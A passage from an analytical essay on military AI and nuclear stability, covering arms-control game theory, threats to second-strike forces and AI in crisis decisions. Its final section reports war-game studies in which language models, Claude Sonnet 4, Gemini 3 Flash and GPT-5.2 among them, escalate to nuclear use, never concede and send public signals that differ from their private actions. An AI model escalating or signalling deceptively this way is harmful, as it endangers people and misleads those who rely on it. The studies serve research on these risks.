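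Gan presents the example as an illustration. He assumes how much the states value each outcome, and his monitoring costs leave out the secrets inspectors might learn. Mutual racing also remains a stable outcome in his model, so two states might never start a pause even if both could gain from it.

### What states could commit to

Before making a commitment, a state has to consider what it would give up and how badly it would suffer if the other side cheated. The main proposals differ greatly on both.

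| Commitment | What each state would do | What it risks if the rival cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Incident notification | Tell the other side about serious AI accidents | Little, beyond having given a warning and received none |
| Autonomous incidents agreement | Share information about AI-enabled systems in the field | Some knowledge of its own systems |
| Human control of nuclear use | Leave every decision to use nuclear weapons to people | Little, if it can still retaliate |
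| Limits on cyber operations | Keep AI-driven attacks away from nuclear command | Possibly its ability to order retaliation |
| Bans on some autonomous weapons | Give up weapons that operate without people | An advantage in battle |
| Limits on frontier training | Stop or limit the training of the most capable models | Possibly its whole position in AI |

Incident notification is a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that lowers the risk of states misreading each other's actions without limiting their forces. Such measures appeal to rivals because both sides would lose if an accident led to war. Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement modeled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement, a Cold War arrangement to keep clashes between warships from escalating. States would tell each other about the AI-enabled systems they deploy, so that they would be less likely to mistake a malfunction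 for an attack.

The agreement could matter because the victim of a drone strike can't tell whether somebody ordered it or the software failed. An explanation from the state that owns the drone is easier to believe if that state described the system beforehand and has reported earlier accidents honestly. Horowitz expects the agreement to work best in peacetime. Some doubt would always remain, because outsiders can't observe how autonomous a system is. A state might also call a deliberate attack an accident, though it could not do this often and still be believed.

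Horowitz warns that the information states share could reveal their capabilities or help a rival make its AI more reliable, and therefore more effective in war. He thinks the easiest measures would be like permissive action links, the locks that prevent anyone without a code from setting off a nuclear weapon. A state could share that kind of technology without making its rival's weapons more powerful. He admits that nobody yet knows what the equivalent for AI would be.

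Horowitz also wants states to agree that people will control every nuclear launch. States could still use AI to recognise missile launches or watch a rival's forces, but not to fire automatically. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* calls for a formal, ideally binding, commitment by the main nuclear powers, and for technical talks on automated "firebreaks" that would stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation. CNAS (2026) urged Trump to reaffirm with China the commitment to human control, and to let working-level experts discuss AI in nuclear operations.

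A state with a secure second-strike capability has little to fear if a rival breaks such a commitment, but states without that capability are the most likely to refuse to make one. The commitment is therefore easiest to get where the danger is smallest. It also does not address Lin's worry about misleading recommendations.

In 2026, Melanie Sisson, who takes part in a long-running dialogue between American and Chinese experts, and her co-author Jiang proposed limits on using AI in cyber operations against nuclear command. Leaders who think an intruder could cut them off from their forces may feel pressure to use those forces early. The strength of this pressure is uncertain. According to *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, some scholars fear that uncertainty about cyber weaknesses will encourage a first strike, while others think connected systems could make both sides more careful.

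A rule against using AI in cyberattacks on nuclear command systems would be difficult to enforce, because a victim may be unable to tell whether AI helped to plan an intrusion. A rule against all cyberattacks on these systems would be easier to state, but each side would have to give up more, since attacking an enemy's command systems could be very useful in a war.

Proposals on autonomous weapons are further from an assurance game. Fujimoto and Benz describe one plan to ban weapons that operate independently of people, agree on how to define levels of autonomy, and make states disclose more about what they build. In *Steps toward AI governance*, Sisson cites the harm AI-enabled weapons may do to civilians, a reason for restraint that doesn't depend on the military balance. But a state that kept to a ban while its rival secretly built the weapons could lose battles, so each side would want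 good evidence that the other was complying.

Fujimoto and Benz doubt that the time has come for full arms control. Governments are still working out what they want from military AI, private companies lead its development, and the technology may change during negotiations. They see confidence-building measures as a way to start earlier. If states wait, their armed forces may come to depend on the weapons, which would make a ban harder to accept.

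Limits on frontier training would be the most demanding commitments for states. They would affect civilian companies as well as armed forces, and a state that complied alone might fall behind in everything that AI can do. They are also the only commitments in the table that would directly slow a race to superintelligence.

The United States and China agreed in May 2026 to open a dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). Experts disagreed about what it should aim for, and Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes two positions. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wanted agreements that would restrict China's AI development and, modestly, America's. The analyst Paul Triolo expected no arms control but hoped for a crisis mechanism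 with red lines on matters such as AI-enabled cyber operations and model theft. The Brookings piece considered both too ambitious for the next phase of the talks. The two governments have since agreed on incident alerts and reached an understanding on human control, which are among the commitments where a state loses least if the other side cheats.

### States that would rather win

The payoff tables assume that both states have the same stakes, but a leading state that expects to win a race might value mutual racing at 3.5 and mutual restraint at only 3. No positive-sum commitment would then be possible, because even an agreement that both sides kept perfectly would leave the leader worse off than a race. In the repeated game, δᵏ would have to be at least (4 − 3)/(4 − 3.5), or 2, which is impossible because a discount factor cannot exceed 1. Better monitoring would not help, because the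 leader would prefer a race even if it were certain that the other state would not cheat.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a critic of talks with China, argues that Beijing likes arms control for AI partly because it is behind, especially in foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build many products. A limit that stops both countries equally sets back the faster-moving one more.

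*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives a more general version of the problem. It defines a state's security as the state's own AI capability minus its rival's, with the rival's capability weighted by the intensity of the rivalry. In this model, a state that slows down alone becomes less secure, so both states cut safety to the minimum.

This explains why states race, but even states that see capability as purely zero-sum can gain from stopping together if racing is dangerous. Suppose each state cares only about being ahead, so that a unit of its own progress is worth 1 to it and a unit of its rival's is worth −1. If both race, their gains cancel out. Suppose also that each state that races creates a danger that lowers both states' payoffs by 0.2. Each then gets −0.4 if both race and 0 if both hold back. A state that raced alone would get 0.8, so they would still need to detect cheating.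 If detection took one round, restraint would hold only if the discount factor, the weight a state gives the next round relative to the current one, were at least 0.67 instead of 0.33.

A leader that expects to win needs a stronger reason for restraint than a follower does. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) says the key question is whether a better chance of winning is worth the greater risk of catastrophe. Suppose a state values winning at 10, losing at −10, a catastrophe at −50 and the present balance at 0. A leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning expects to gain 6 from a race that ends without catastrophe, so it should prefer restraint only if it thinks the chance of catastrophe is above about 11 per cent. A follower with a 20 per cent chance of winning should prefer restraint even if there is no risk of catastrophe.

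The figures are illustrative, but they show what the two governments would disagree about. The follower has reason to exaggerate the danger, and the leader has reason to suspect it of doing so. Independent evidence about the risks of AI could therefore do more to help them reach an agreement than further statements of goodwill.

States can also make an unequal deal fairer by adding compensation. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a bargain in which the state that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. Each state keeps to the bargain because it expects to lose more by breaking it. This compensates the follower, but a leader that expects to win would also need a reason to agree, so the follower would have to offer something the leader wants, perhaps outside AI. Stafford and Trager also find that when the rewards of being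 ahead are high, such a bargain works for some sizes of the gap between the rivals but not others.

The National Institute for Public Policy also says that China intends to cheat. It argues that courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not, much as Germany evaded the Treaty of Versailles. A commitment doesn't depend on good intentions if each side can detect violations quickly, but Chinese violations may take longer to detect because China is less open. If American cheating came to light after one round and Chinese cheating after five, then by the earlier calculation the United States would need a discount factor of at least 0.33 to keep the agreement, and China would need at least 0.80. Identical inspections for both countries would then be too weak, so negotiators would have to design them around the more secretive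 one.

Most of these difficulties concern limits on capability and matter much less for commitments to notify other states of incidents or to keep nuclear use under human control, because a state with better AI has no more to gain from an accidental war than a state with worse AI. A government could reject every limit on frontier training and still have good reason to make these narrower commitments.

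## Whether AI can expose the forces that guarantee retaliation

All four views of what states should do about military AI depend on whether a nuclear power could still retaliate after an attack by a rival with much better AI. If it could not, the winner of an AI race could disarm it, and both racing and sabotage would make more sense.

Lalwani and Winter-Levy described to 80,000 Hours three ways to escape retaliation: destroying a rival's nuclear weapons, disabling its command networks and shooting down the missiles that survive. An attacker would probably try all three together, since success at one makes the others easier.

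### How close to perfect an attack must be

If the rival has 100 launchers instead of the 20 in the earlier example, and the attempts to destroy them are again independent, the attacker's chances are much worse.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance of destroying all 100 | Launchers left on average |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 5 |
| 99% | 37% | 1 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 0.1 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 0.01 |

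An attacker that improved from 95 to 99 per cent against a state's nuclear forces would still be more likely than not to face retaliation, although the same improvement would be a major success in a conventional war.

Winter-Levy describes two schools of thought on whether an attacker has to destroy a rival's entire nuclear arsenal. Most academics think that destroying 90 per cent of a large arsenal achieves nothing useful, because the remaining weapons could still devastate the attacker. China, for example, would have about 60 of its roughly 620 warheads left. The other school favours "damage limitation", which has long been US policy. It holds that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty, so even an imperfect ability to destroy a rival's weapons is worth having. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* reports that some optimists argue even a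 vulnerable arsenal deters, because a small probability of retaliation is enough.

AI that improves an attacker's odds without making success nearly certain therefore matters little to the first school but a great deal to the second. It would also lower Ellsberg's threshold for striking first in a crisis.

### Silos and mobile launchers

*The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017) makes the most prominent argument that nuclear forces are becoming easier to destroy. States protect their weapons by hardening them, hiding them and keeping many of them. Lieber and Press argue that better accuracy has undermined hardening, that better sensors are undermining concealment, and that cuts since the Cold War have left fewer weapons to spare.

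*Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a summary for the Belfer Center, gives strong evidence that hardening protects silos much less than it once did. It estimates that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and has about a 90 per cent chance today. Better guidance and navigation caused this change, not modern AI. A state that relies on silo-based missiles must now worry about losing most of them unless it launches before the attack arrives.

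Mobile launchers, which are large trucks that carry missiles, depend on concealment. Russia and China have them, but the United States does not. In the 1991 Gulf War the American-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. Since then satellites and drones have multiplied, and they collect more data than human analysts can examine, but AI is well suited to examining it. Winter-Levy notes that China parades its launchers through Beijing, which gives foreign developers pictures they can use to train software to recognise them. He thinks AI could cut the area an attacker has to search by orders of magnitude.

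The time between sightings matters a great deal. A truck that travels at 40 km an hour may be anywhere within 40 km of its last known position after an hour, an area of about 5,000 square kilometres. If satellites pass every six minutes, it can have gone only 4 km, and the area shrinks to about 50. Ten times as many passes make the area a hundred times smaller. (Roads and terrain would shrink both figures.)

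But the defender has inexpensive countermeasures. Lalwani lists netting over roads, tunnels, short, well-timed moves, and decoy vehicles. If each of 100 launchers has four convincing decoys, an attacker who cannot tell them apart must destroy 500 vehicles instead of 100. The defender can do all of this without matching the attacker's AI. Even so, mobile launchers seem more exposed than submarines, because satellites can observe the land far better than the sea.

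### Submarines

Seawater blocks radar and most light, so navies search for submarines mainly by sound. Passive sonar picks up the noise a submarine makes. Active sonar sends out pulses and picks up their echoes, but a submarine can usually detect the pulses from much further away than the searcher can detect the echoes. Modern submarines are so quiet that a British one and a French one collided in the Atlantic in 2009.

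A submarine that escapes tracking is also hard to find again. At 5 knots, a slow and quiet speed, it may be anywhere within 120 nautical miles after 24 hours. That circle covers about 45,000 square nautical miles (155,000 square kilometres), which is larger than England. After two days the area is four times as large.

Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, calculates how long an American campaign to find five Russian or Chinese missile submarines would take. Each patrols an area of 600,000 square kilometres, and the United States sends two attack submarines into each area. He makes the search unrealistically easy by assuming that the attack submarines know the boundaries, detect anything within 10 km, have no false alarms and meet no opposition. If the missile submarines stood still, finding them all would take 63 days. But a moving submarine can enter water that has already been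 searched, so it would take about 180 days to reach a 95 per cent chance of finding each one. Even then, the chance of having found all five is only 0.95⁵, or 77 per cent, and the attack submarines would have to keep following the first while they looked for the last.

AI could help most with false alarms. Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, said in Breaking Defense's *Transparent Sea* (2024) that submarine hunters have good sensors but more messy data than people can sort. Suppose a network checks a million patches of sea every hour, ten of which contain a submarine. If it detects 90 per cent of the submarines and wrongly reports one in every thousand empty patches, it produces 9 real contacts and about 1,000 false ones. Software that cut the false contacts tenfold would leave 9 real contacts among about 109, which ships and aircraft might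 be able to check.

AI can also combine weak clues about a submarine's location. Finabel (2026), a body for cooperation between European armies, describes how searchers simulate many possible paths for a submarine, give each a probability and update it as signals arrive. However, passive sonar cannot reliably tell a submarine armed with nuclear missiles from a non-nuclear one, and growing traffic is making the oceans noisier.

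Better software cannot recover a signal that is lost in noise. Stefanick cites theoretical work showing that when false alarms become too dense, a tracking system can lose its targets even with unlimited computing power. Defenders can exploit this by adding noise and decoys. A looped recording of a real submarine may be enough to fool a distant listener in shallow water.

The most recent academic assessment is also reassuring. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, considers quantum sensors, AI, space-based sensors and advanced acoustics. He finds that only AI applied to passive sonar improves detection, that the improvement is incremental, and that a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. *Transparent Oceans?* (2020) looked ahead to the 2050s and warned that avoiding detection may become impossible. The two disagree partly because they cover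 different periods. The longer forecast still matters to governments, because submarines that enter service in the 2030s should still be at sea in the 2050s.

The danger also differs between countries. American missile submarines can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of open ocean. Russian and Chinese submarines have to pass American allies to reach it, so they mostly stay in defended waters near home, which strategists call bastions. Lieber and Press point out that the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol during parts of the Cold War. Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas objected in *New Era or New Error?* (2019) that Lieber and Press had given no technically valid basis for thinking American submarines vulnerable. These points can both be right, because the first is about Soviet submarines and the second is about American ones.

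Stefanick doubts that the United States will regain its Cold War advantage. Russian submarines have become much quieter, and the US Navy had 50 attack submarines in 2022, down from 96 in 1985. He also expects AI and underwater drones to help defenders of bastions before they help intruders. A defender can use loud active sonar, seabed sensors connected to the shore, and drones that recharge nearby, while an intruder has to stay silent and carry its own power. The longer the intruder searches, the more likely it is to pass one of the defender's sensors.

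### Quantum sensors

Quantum sensors use the behaviour of atoms to measure very small changes in magnetic fields or gravity. A submarine's steel hull slightly distorts the earth's magnetic field, and aircraft have long carried instruments that can detect the distortion at short range.

According to Stefanick, a submarine's magnetic distortion is typically detectable at about 1 km. Some claim that quantum magnetometers could detect missile submarines at 6 km, but he does not treat that range as demonstrated. The distortion weakens with the cube of the distance, so it is 216 times fainter at 6 km than at 1 km. Magnetic decoys could easily fool a sensor sensitive enough to detect it, and some quantum sensors need cooling that is hard to provide outside a laboratory. He sees no clear advantage in gravity sensors. Electric fields are detectable only within tens of metres.

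If the range really were 6 km, an aircraft flying at 400 km an hour could sweep the 155,000-square-kilometre circle in about 32 hours, compared with about eight days at a range of 1 km. But it would have to fly over the right patch of ocean, and Russia and China can defend the airspace above their bastions.

Public claims go well beyond this evidence. The UK Defence Journal expects networks of intelligent machines, with quantum magnetometers among their sensors, to make even the quietest submarines harder to hide. The Guardian notes that most announcements of rapid progress in detecting submarines come from China and that much of their content is speculative. China has an obvious reason to make its rivals doubt their submarines. Sanchez finds no real improvement in detection from quantum sensors. 9DASHLINE's *Quantum sensors and submarine invulnerability* says that, if research continues,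 these sensors could improve detection over two or three decades, but probably not enough to threaten deterrence.

### Command networks

An attacker that cannot find every weapon might try to stop the order to fire from reaching the weapons that survive. The American command network has more than 150 systems, including satellites, radars, aircraft and bunkers. Some states have command bunkers 700 metres underground, and AI does not make those easier to destroy. Winter-Levy thinks AI-assisted cyberattacks are the most plausible threat to command networks, but also the hardest to assess. An attacker could not test its software on the real network without risking discovery, and a victim that discovered the test might mistake it for the start of a war.

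Disrupting a government's command of its forces may not prevent retaliation. Each British missile submarine carries a sealed letter in which the prime minister may have instructed the commander to retaliate if the country is destroyed. Disrupting command is therefore more likely to delay a response than to prevent one. A delay could still give the attacker more time to find launchers it had missed.

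### Missile defence

Missile defence has to detect a launch, track warheads moving at about 20 times the speed of sound and hit them, all in less than 30 minutes. Most interceptors meet the warheads in space, where light decoys travel alongside them. A decoy usually costs much less than an interceptor, so a defender that cannot tell decoys from warheads runs out of interceptors before the attacker runs out of decoys.

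The alternative is to hit the rocket in its first few minutes, before it releases anything. This requires interceptors in orbit, and most of them will be over the wrong part of the world when a missile is launched. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay, estimates that the United States would need more than 1,600 interceptors to be confident of stopping a single North Korean Hwasong-18. If that is about right, a fleet of 30,000 could stop fewer than 20 such missiles launched together from one area. Faster-burning rockets would leave less time and require more interceptors.

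The Trump administration has estimated that Golden Dome, the national missile shield it is trying to build, will take three years. Even if this optimistic schedule holds, rivals will have three years to respond. Winter-Levy estimates that a system that might block North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's, would cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years.

AI could improve a missile shield by predicting trajectories, combining data from many sensors and helping to design lighter interceptors. It might also learn to recognise decoys, but it would need reliable data on how they behave. Rivals can withhold that data or corrupt it by making their decoys behave misleadingly in tests. They can also attack the shield or use weapons that avoid it, such as Russia's Poseidon underwater drone.

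A missile shield is most useful to a state that strikes first. Suppose an attack has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 single-warhead missiles, and the attacker's shield stops 80 per cent of the survivors. Each missile then has a 1 per cent chance of surviving the attack and getting past the shield (0.05 × 0.2), so the attacker's chance of escaping retaliation rises from 0.6 per cent without the shield to 37 per cent with it. The same shield would offer little protection against an attack by all 100 missiles, since about 20 would get through. A rival may therefore see even a mediocre shield as preparation for a first strike, whatever its owner intends.

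### What a large lead in AI could change

Pimpale argues that a country with a large lead in AI could acquire a realistic ability to disarm its rivals by the mid-2030s. He thinks disarming strikes have been impractical mainly because the satellites, drones and interceptors they require cost too much, and that AI could cut the cost of developing and making them by an order of magnitude. His argument does not rely on a scientific breakthrough.

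His argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares what one side pays for a weapon with what the other pays to counter it. If a missile costs $1 million and stopping it costs $10 million, the missile's owner can always afford to build more. If the cost of stopping it falls to $100,000, the advantage reverses. Building more launchers, the traditional reply to such a threat, would then bankrupt the missile's owner before its opponent.

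These illustrative figures require costs to fall a hundredfold, since a tenfold fall would only make the interceptor as expensive as the missile. Even a tenfold fall may be hard to achieve. Pimpale bases his case partly on the accounts of two rocket companies, where research takes 28 to 48 per cent of spending, and administration and sales another 21 to 22 per cent. If AI eliminated all of that spending, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest goes on production, so a tenfold saving would also require cutting production costs by at least two-thirds. Pimpale replies that production also includes a lot of desk work, that parts are expensive mainly because of research and testing, and that secrecy and regulation inflate the price of military equipment. These are good reasons to expect large savings, but they do not show that costs would fall tenfold or more.

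To find submarines, he would use fleets of radar satellites, which can sometimes detect a submarine's wake on the surface, and satellites that shine lasers into the sea. Underwater drones would then follow the submarines. Stefanick finds physical obstacles to each of these methods. Wakes become much harder to detect when a submarine is slow and deep or the wind is strong. Lasers cannot penetrate thick cloud, which covers between half and four-fifths of the Taiwan Strait on average. They would also give a false contact for any object of about the right width.

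The disagreement is sharpest over drones. Battery-powered drones would have to follow a submarine in relays. Stefanick calculates that covering 10 million square kilometres of ocean would take about 100,000 of them if they can signal to each other over 10 km, plus many more in transit or under repair. He calls this impractical. Pimpale could answer that it is impractical only at today's prices: 100,000 drones at $10 million each would cost $1 trillion, but a tenfold price cut would reduce that to $100 billion, which a superpower could afford. Even if drones were cheaper, though, a signal loud enough to carry 10 km would probably alert the submarine.

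AI might also speed up the science of detection. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster. Before the last of twelve planned American Columbia-class submarines made its first patrol, sensing technology would be 50 years beyond the level otherwise expected when that submarine retired.

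They offer this as a scenario, not a forecast, and faster research cannot produce a detection method that physics rules out. Rivals with good AI would also speed up their own work on quieter submarines and decoys. But the more reassuring studies assume that research will continue at its current pace. Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years, but at ten times that pace, 20 years of research would take two.

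The outcome then depends on whether the leader advances faster than its rivals can adapt. Winter-Levy expects even a sudden breakthrough to reach armed forces slowly, because they have to test equipment, train people and rewrite plans. Rivals would also notice a large project, such as launching thousands of satellites, and could respond before it was complete. They might not notice if the leader became much better at analysing intelligence it already collected, so this is the most likely source of a dangerous surprise.

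A rival's own AI may do more to protect its ability to retaliate than the size of its arsenal. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes that the United States probably could not disarm China, despite China's smaller arsenal, because China has an AI industry that could help it keep up. Russia has many more warheads but little capacity to compete in AI, so its position may weaken over time. Nuclear powers with neither a large arsenal nor the capacity to compete in AI would be the most exposed.

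### How countermeasures can make a crisis worse

Most of the ways to protect a nuclear force also make accidents or misjudgements more likely.

| Countermeasure | How it protects retaliation | New danger |
|---|---|---|
| More warheads and launchers | Some are likelier to survive | Rivals build more too |
| Launch on warning | Missiles leave before the attack arrives | A false alarm could start a war |
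| Launchers that move faster and more often | Sightings go out of date sooner | More accidents with nuclear weapons |
| Fewer radio signals | The enemy has less to intercept | Leaders have less control over their forces |
| Authority for commanders to fire on their own | Retaliation survives the loss of the government | Unauthorised or mistaken use |
| Attacks on satellites | The enemy loses sight of the launchers | The enemy may think a nuclear attack has begun |

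China's build-up is an example of the first of these, although China may have other motives. *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity* (Lieber and Press, 2023) cites a Pentagon projection that China would have at least 1,500 warheads by 2035. If China's aim is a secure second strike, a larger arsenal could make a crisis safer even while it contributes to an arms race.

Launch on warning is more dangerous, and attackers can reduce its value by shortening the warning time. Pimpale notes that missiles fired from submarines on low trajectories could travel 2,000 km in about ten minutes. A state that feared such an attack would have more reason to act on a warning, even though it had less time to check it.

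China's nuclear-armed submarines share their bastions with ordinary attack submarines, which the United States would want to sink in a conventional war. While hunting them, it could threaten or destroy part of China's nuclear deterrent, whether it meant to or not. Stefanick cites advice that American leaders might have to give up some conventional advantages to avoid this.

Like Schelling, Lieber and Press warn that cutting nuclear weapons can weaken deterrence, especially while conventional missiles, sensors and cyber tools keep improving. They also want the United States to improve its ability to destroy other states' nuclear forces. They accept that this may provoke an arms race but think one is nearly inevitable, because the sensors and precise weapons that modern armies need for conventional wars also threaten nuclear forces. Their warning about cuts is sound if agreements limit only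 warheads. It is also a reason to limit interceptors or anti-submarine forces along with warheads, though a state that leads in those technologies would have to agree to give up some of its advantage.

### What evidence would settle the question

Navies could partly test whether AI can expose submarines by trying to find their own. The searchers would start without knowing the submarine's location, and its crew could use decoys and change their habits. If the searchers could find the submarine and follow it for weeks with few false alarms, submarines of that type would no longer be safe. The searchers would have to repeat the result in different seas and against several submarines at once, since an attacker would need to know where all of them were at the same time.

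A navy that could find its rival's submarines would keep this secret, so the public would probably not hear about it. Outsiders would have to look for indirect signs, such as a government moving warheads off its submarines or suddenly changing where they patrol, though these could have other causes.

Pimpale's argument is easier to check. If he is right, satellites, drones and interceptors should become far cheaper in countries with the best AI than in countries without it. If costs there fell to a half or a third of what they were, most of the old advantages of defence would remain. A fall to a tenth or less, with no similar fall among rivals, would be a serious warning.

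Even savings on that scale would not prove that a complete disarming strike could work, since nobody can rehearse one.

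## Whether AI in decision-making makes crises escalate

A state whose nuclear forces are safe from a first strike can still go to war by mistake, because its leaders act on warnings, intelligence reports and lists of options, and AI can shape all of these. Writers on the subject tend to run several dangers together. There are at least four, and the evidence for them is very uneven:

- less time to decide, because AI speeds up an enemy's operations or a state's own
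- false or skewed warning, when software reports an attack that is not happening or misdescribes a real event
- automation bias, or too much trust in a machine's output
- interaction between automated systems, when two sides' machines respond to each other in ways nobody intended, faster than people can step in.

These dangers depend on each other. Automation bias does harm mainly when the machine is wrong, because people who trust it too much may not catch a false warning. Time pressure makes this more likely by leaving them less time to check.

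### Petrov and Perimeter

In September 1983, Stanislav Petrov reported a false alarm from Oko, the Soviet early-warning system, as a malfunction. If he had not, his superiors would have had only minutes to respond. Horowitz calls the incident the most prominent public example of a machine error nearly starting a nuclear war. Petrov later explained that Oko had shown only five missiles and that he did not believe anyone would start a nuclear war with five, a judgment based on knowledge the computer did not have.

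A false alarm is more dangerous in a crisis than on an ordinary day, because officers have more reason to believe it. Suppose a warning system never misses an attack and raises a false alarm on one day in a thousand. On an ordinary day, when the chance of an attack is perhaps 1 in 100,000, an alarm means about a 1 per cent chance that an attack is under way. If a crisis raises the chance of an attack that day to 1 in 100, the same alarm means about a 91 per cent chance. An officer who believed it then would be reasoning correctly but would still be wrong about one time in eleven.

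The usual protection against false alarms is a second sensor that works differently, such as a ground radar alongside a satellite. If each gives a false alarm on one day in a thousand, and their errors are independent, both will give one on the same day about once in a million days. AI could strengthen this protection by reducing each sensor's false alarms. But if one model combines the data from both sensors and reports a single conclusion, AI could also weaken it, because a single error in the model can produce a false warning even when both sensors are working correctly.

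The Soviet Union designed another system, Perimeter, to guarantee retaliation if an attack killed the country's leaders. Horowitz notes that experts disagree about how it worked and whether Moscow ever fully deployed it. By most accounts, if it detected a nuclear attack, it would try to contact the General Staff. If nobody answered, it would transfer launch authority to local commanders and fire communication rockets that carried the order to launch. The American system required a person to activate the launch order, but then it also sent the order to the forces automatically.

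Perimeter could have made a crisis safer, because leaders who knew that retaliation would follow even if they died had less reason to fire on a doubtful warning. But if the system had falsely detected an attack and also lost contact with the General Staff, the result could have been a launch that no leader ordered.

Oko and Perimeter show that false warning and delegated launch are real problems in nuclear forces. But neither system used machine learning, so they don't show whether AI would make those problems better or worse.

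### Experiments on people

The best test of automation bias in a security setting is *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Horowitz and Lauren Kahn. They asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from a person or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew a lot. A short training course may therefore move people from distrust to overconfidence, which is a problem for armed forces that are giving chatbots to everyone at once. But the participants were members of the public doing a task with nothing at stake, and trained officers might behave differently.

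More recent research on chatbots has found similar effects. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) describes research at the Wharton business school in which people who used language models spent less and less time checking the results and relied on the model's judgement even when they knew it was wrong. The researchers call this "cognitive surrender". In a Princeton study, a popular chatbot's default behaviour made people more confident without bringing them closer to the truth. Defense One (2026) warns that AI tools may discourage experienced analysts from using the intuition that helps them spot rare exceptions. Petrov's doubt about the five missiles was arguably this kind of intuition.

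Because of automation bias, better software can make a state less safe. If a system produces ten serious false warnings a year and its operators catch 99 per cent of them, one gets through every ten years. If an improved version produces only five, but its operators trust it more and so catch only 95 per cent, one gets through every four years.

Some leaders might want less human control. In *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), Schwartz and Horowitz tested nuclear threats on British members of Parliament and the British public, using an imagined Russian invasion of Estonia. According to Payne's summary of this line of work in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because they reduce human control. The reasoning is the same as in Schelling's rocking boat, because a leader who threatens to launch may be bluffing, but cannot back down if a machine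 will launch regardless of what the leader wants.

If such threats work, they could prevent some wars but make those that still occur more likely to start by accident. They also give a state a reason to avoid or break the pledges of human control that most nuclear powers have made. However, the respondents were judging a hypothetical threat. A real government would also have to convince its rival that the machine existed and that nobody could switch it off.

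Erik Lin-Greenberg's experiments give a reason for optimism about uncrewed machines. For *Wargame of Drones* (2022), he ran national security professionals through crisis games that were identical except that the enemy shot down either a drone or a crewed aircraft. Those who lost a drone escalated less because nobody had died and they felt less need to retaliate.

The total effect on escalation depends on how often states use drones. If they send drones into three times as many confrontations, and each loss is half as likely to escalate, the overall risk goes up by half. The drones in the games were also under remote control, so the games leave out the doubt about intent that autonomous weapons create.

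### Language models in war games

Researchers have also let language models make the decisions themselves. In the earliest well-known study, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had several models run invented countries. Most of the models escalated, suddenly and without a reliable pattern. Some began arms races, which in rare cases ended in nuclear use. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave the same US–China crisis, without nuclear options, to models and to human experts. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and the models' choices shifted with details of the scenario. Both studies used models that companies have long since replaced.

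Payne's study, published in February 2026, used newer models: GPT-5.2 from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic and Gemini 3 Flash from Google. Each played the leader of one of two nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

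In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at once, choosing from 30 options, described in words, that ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of going one to three steps further than the model had chosen. Only the model that had chosen the action was told that this was an accident.

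Payne scores the options on a scale that goes up to 1,000. Its thresholds include 450 for the use of tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons, 850 for a threat of strategic nuclear attack and 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached each level.

| Model | Tactical use (450) | Strategic threat (850) | All-out war (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
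| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side reached the tactical level in 95 per cent of games. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear-level actions. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing badly.

All-out war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because the accident rule pushed a less severe choice to the top of the scale.

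GPT-5.2 changed most between games with and without a deadline. Without one, it was restrained and lost all four of its matches against other models. When games had to end by a set turn, it won six of eight, and its median peak on the scale rose from 175 to 900. Payne suspects that training on human ratings, which tend to reward cautious answers, gave it a habit of restraint that a deadline could override, but he can't confirm this without access to OpenAI's training.

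The change also misled GPT-5.2's opponents. In one game, Claude was close to total victory and interpreted GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then escalated abruptly to a strategic nuclear threat and won. A model used to write intelligence assessments could fail in the same way, predicting a rival's actions well only until the rival changed its behavior.

The models in these games had as long as they needed for every move, so the deadlines are not evidence that having less time to think leads to escalation. A deadline meant that the game would soon be over, so a reputation for restraint was no longer useful. Payne also points out that the games with deadlines used different scenarios from those without, so he can't fully separate the effects of deadline and scenario.

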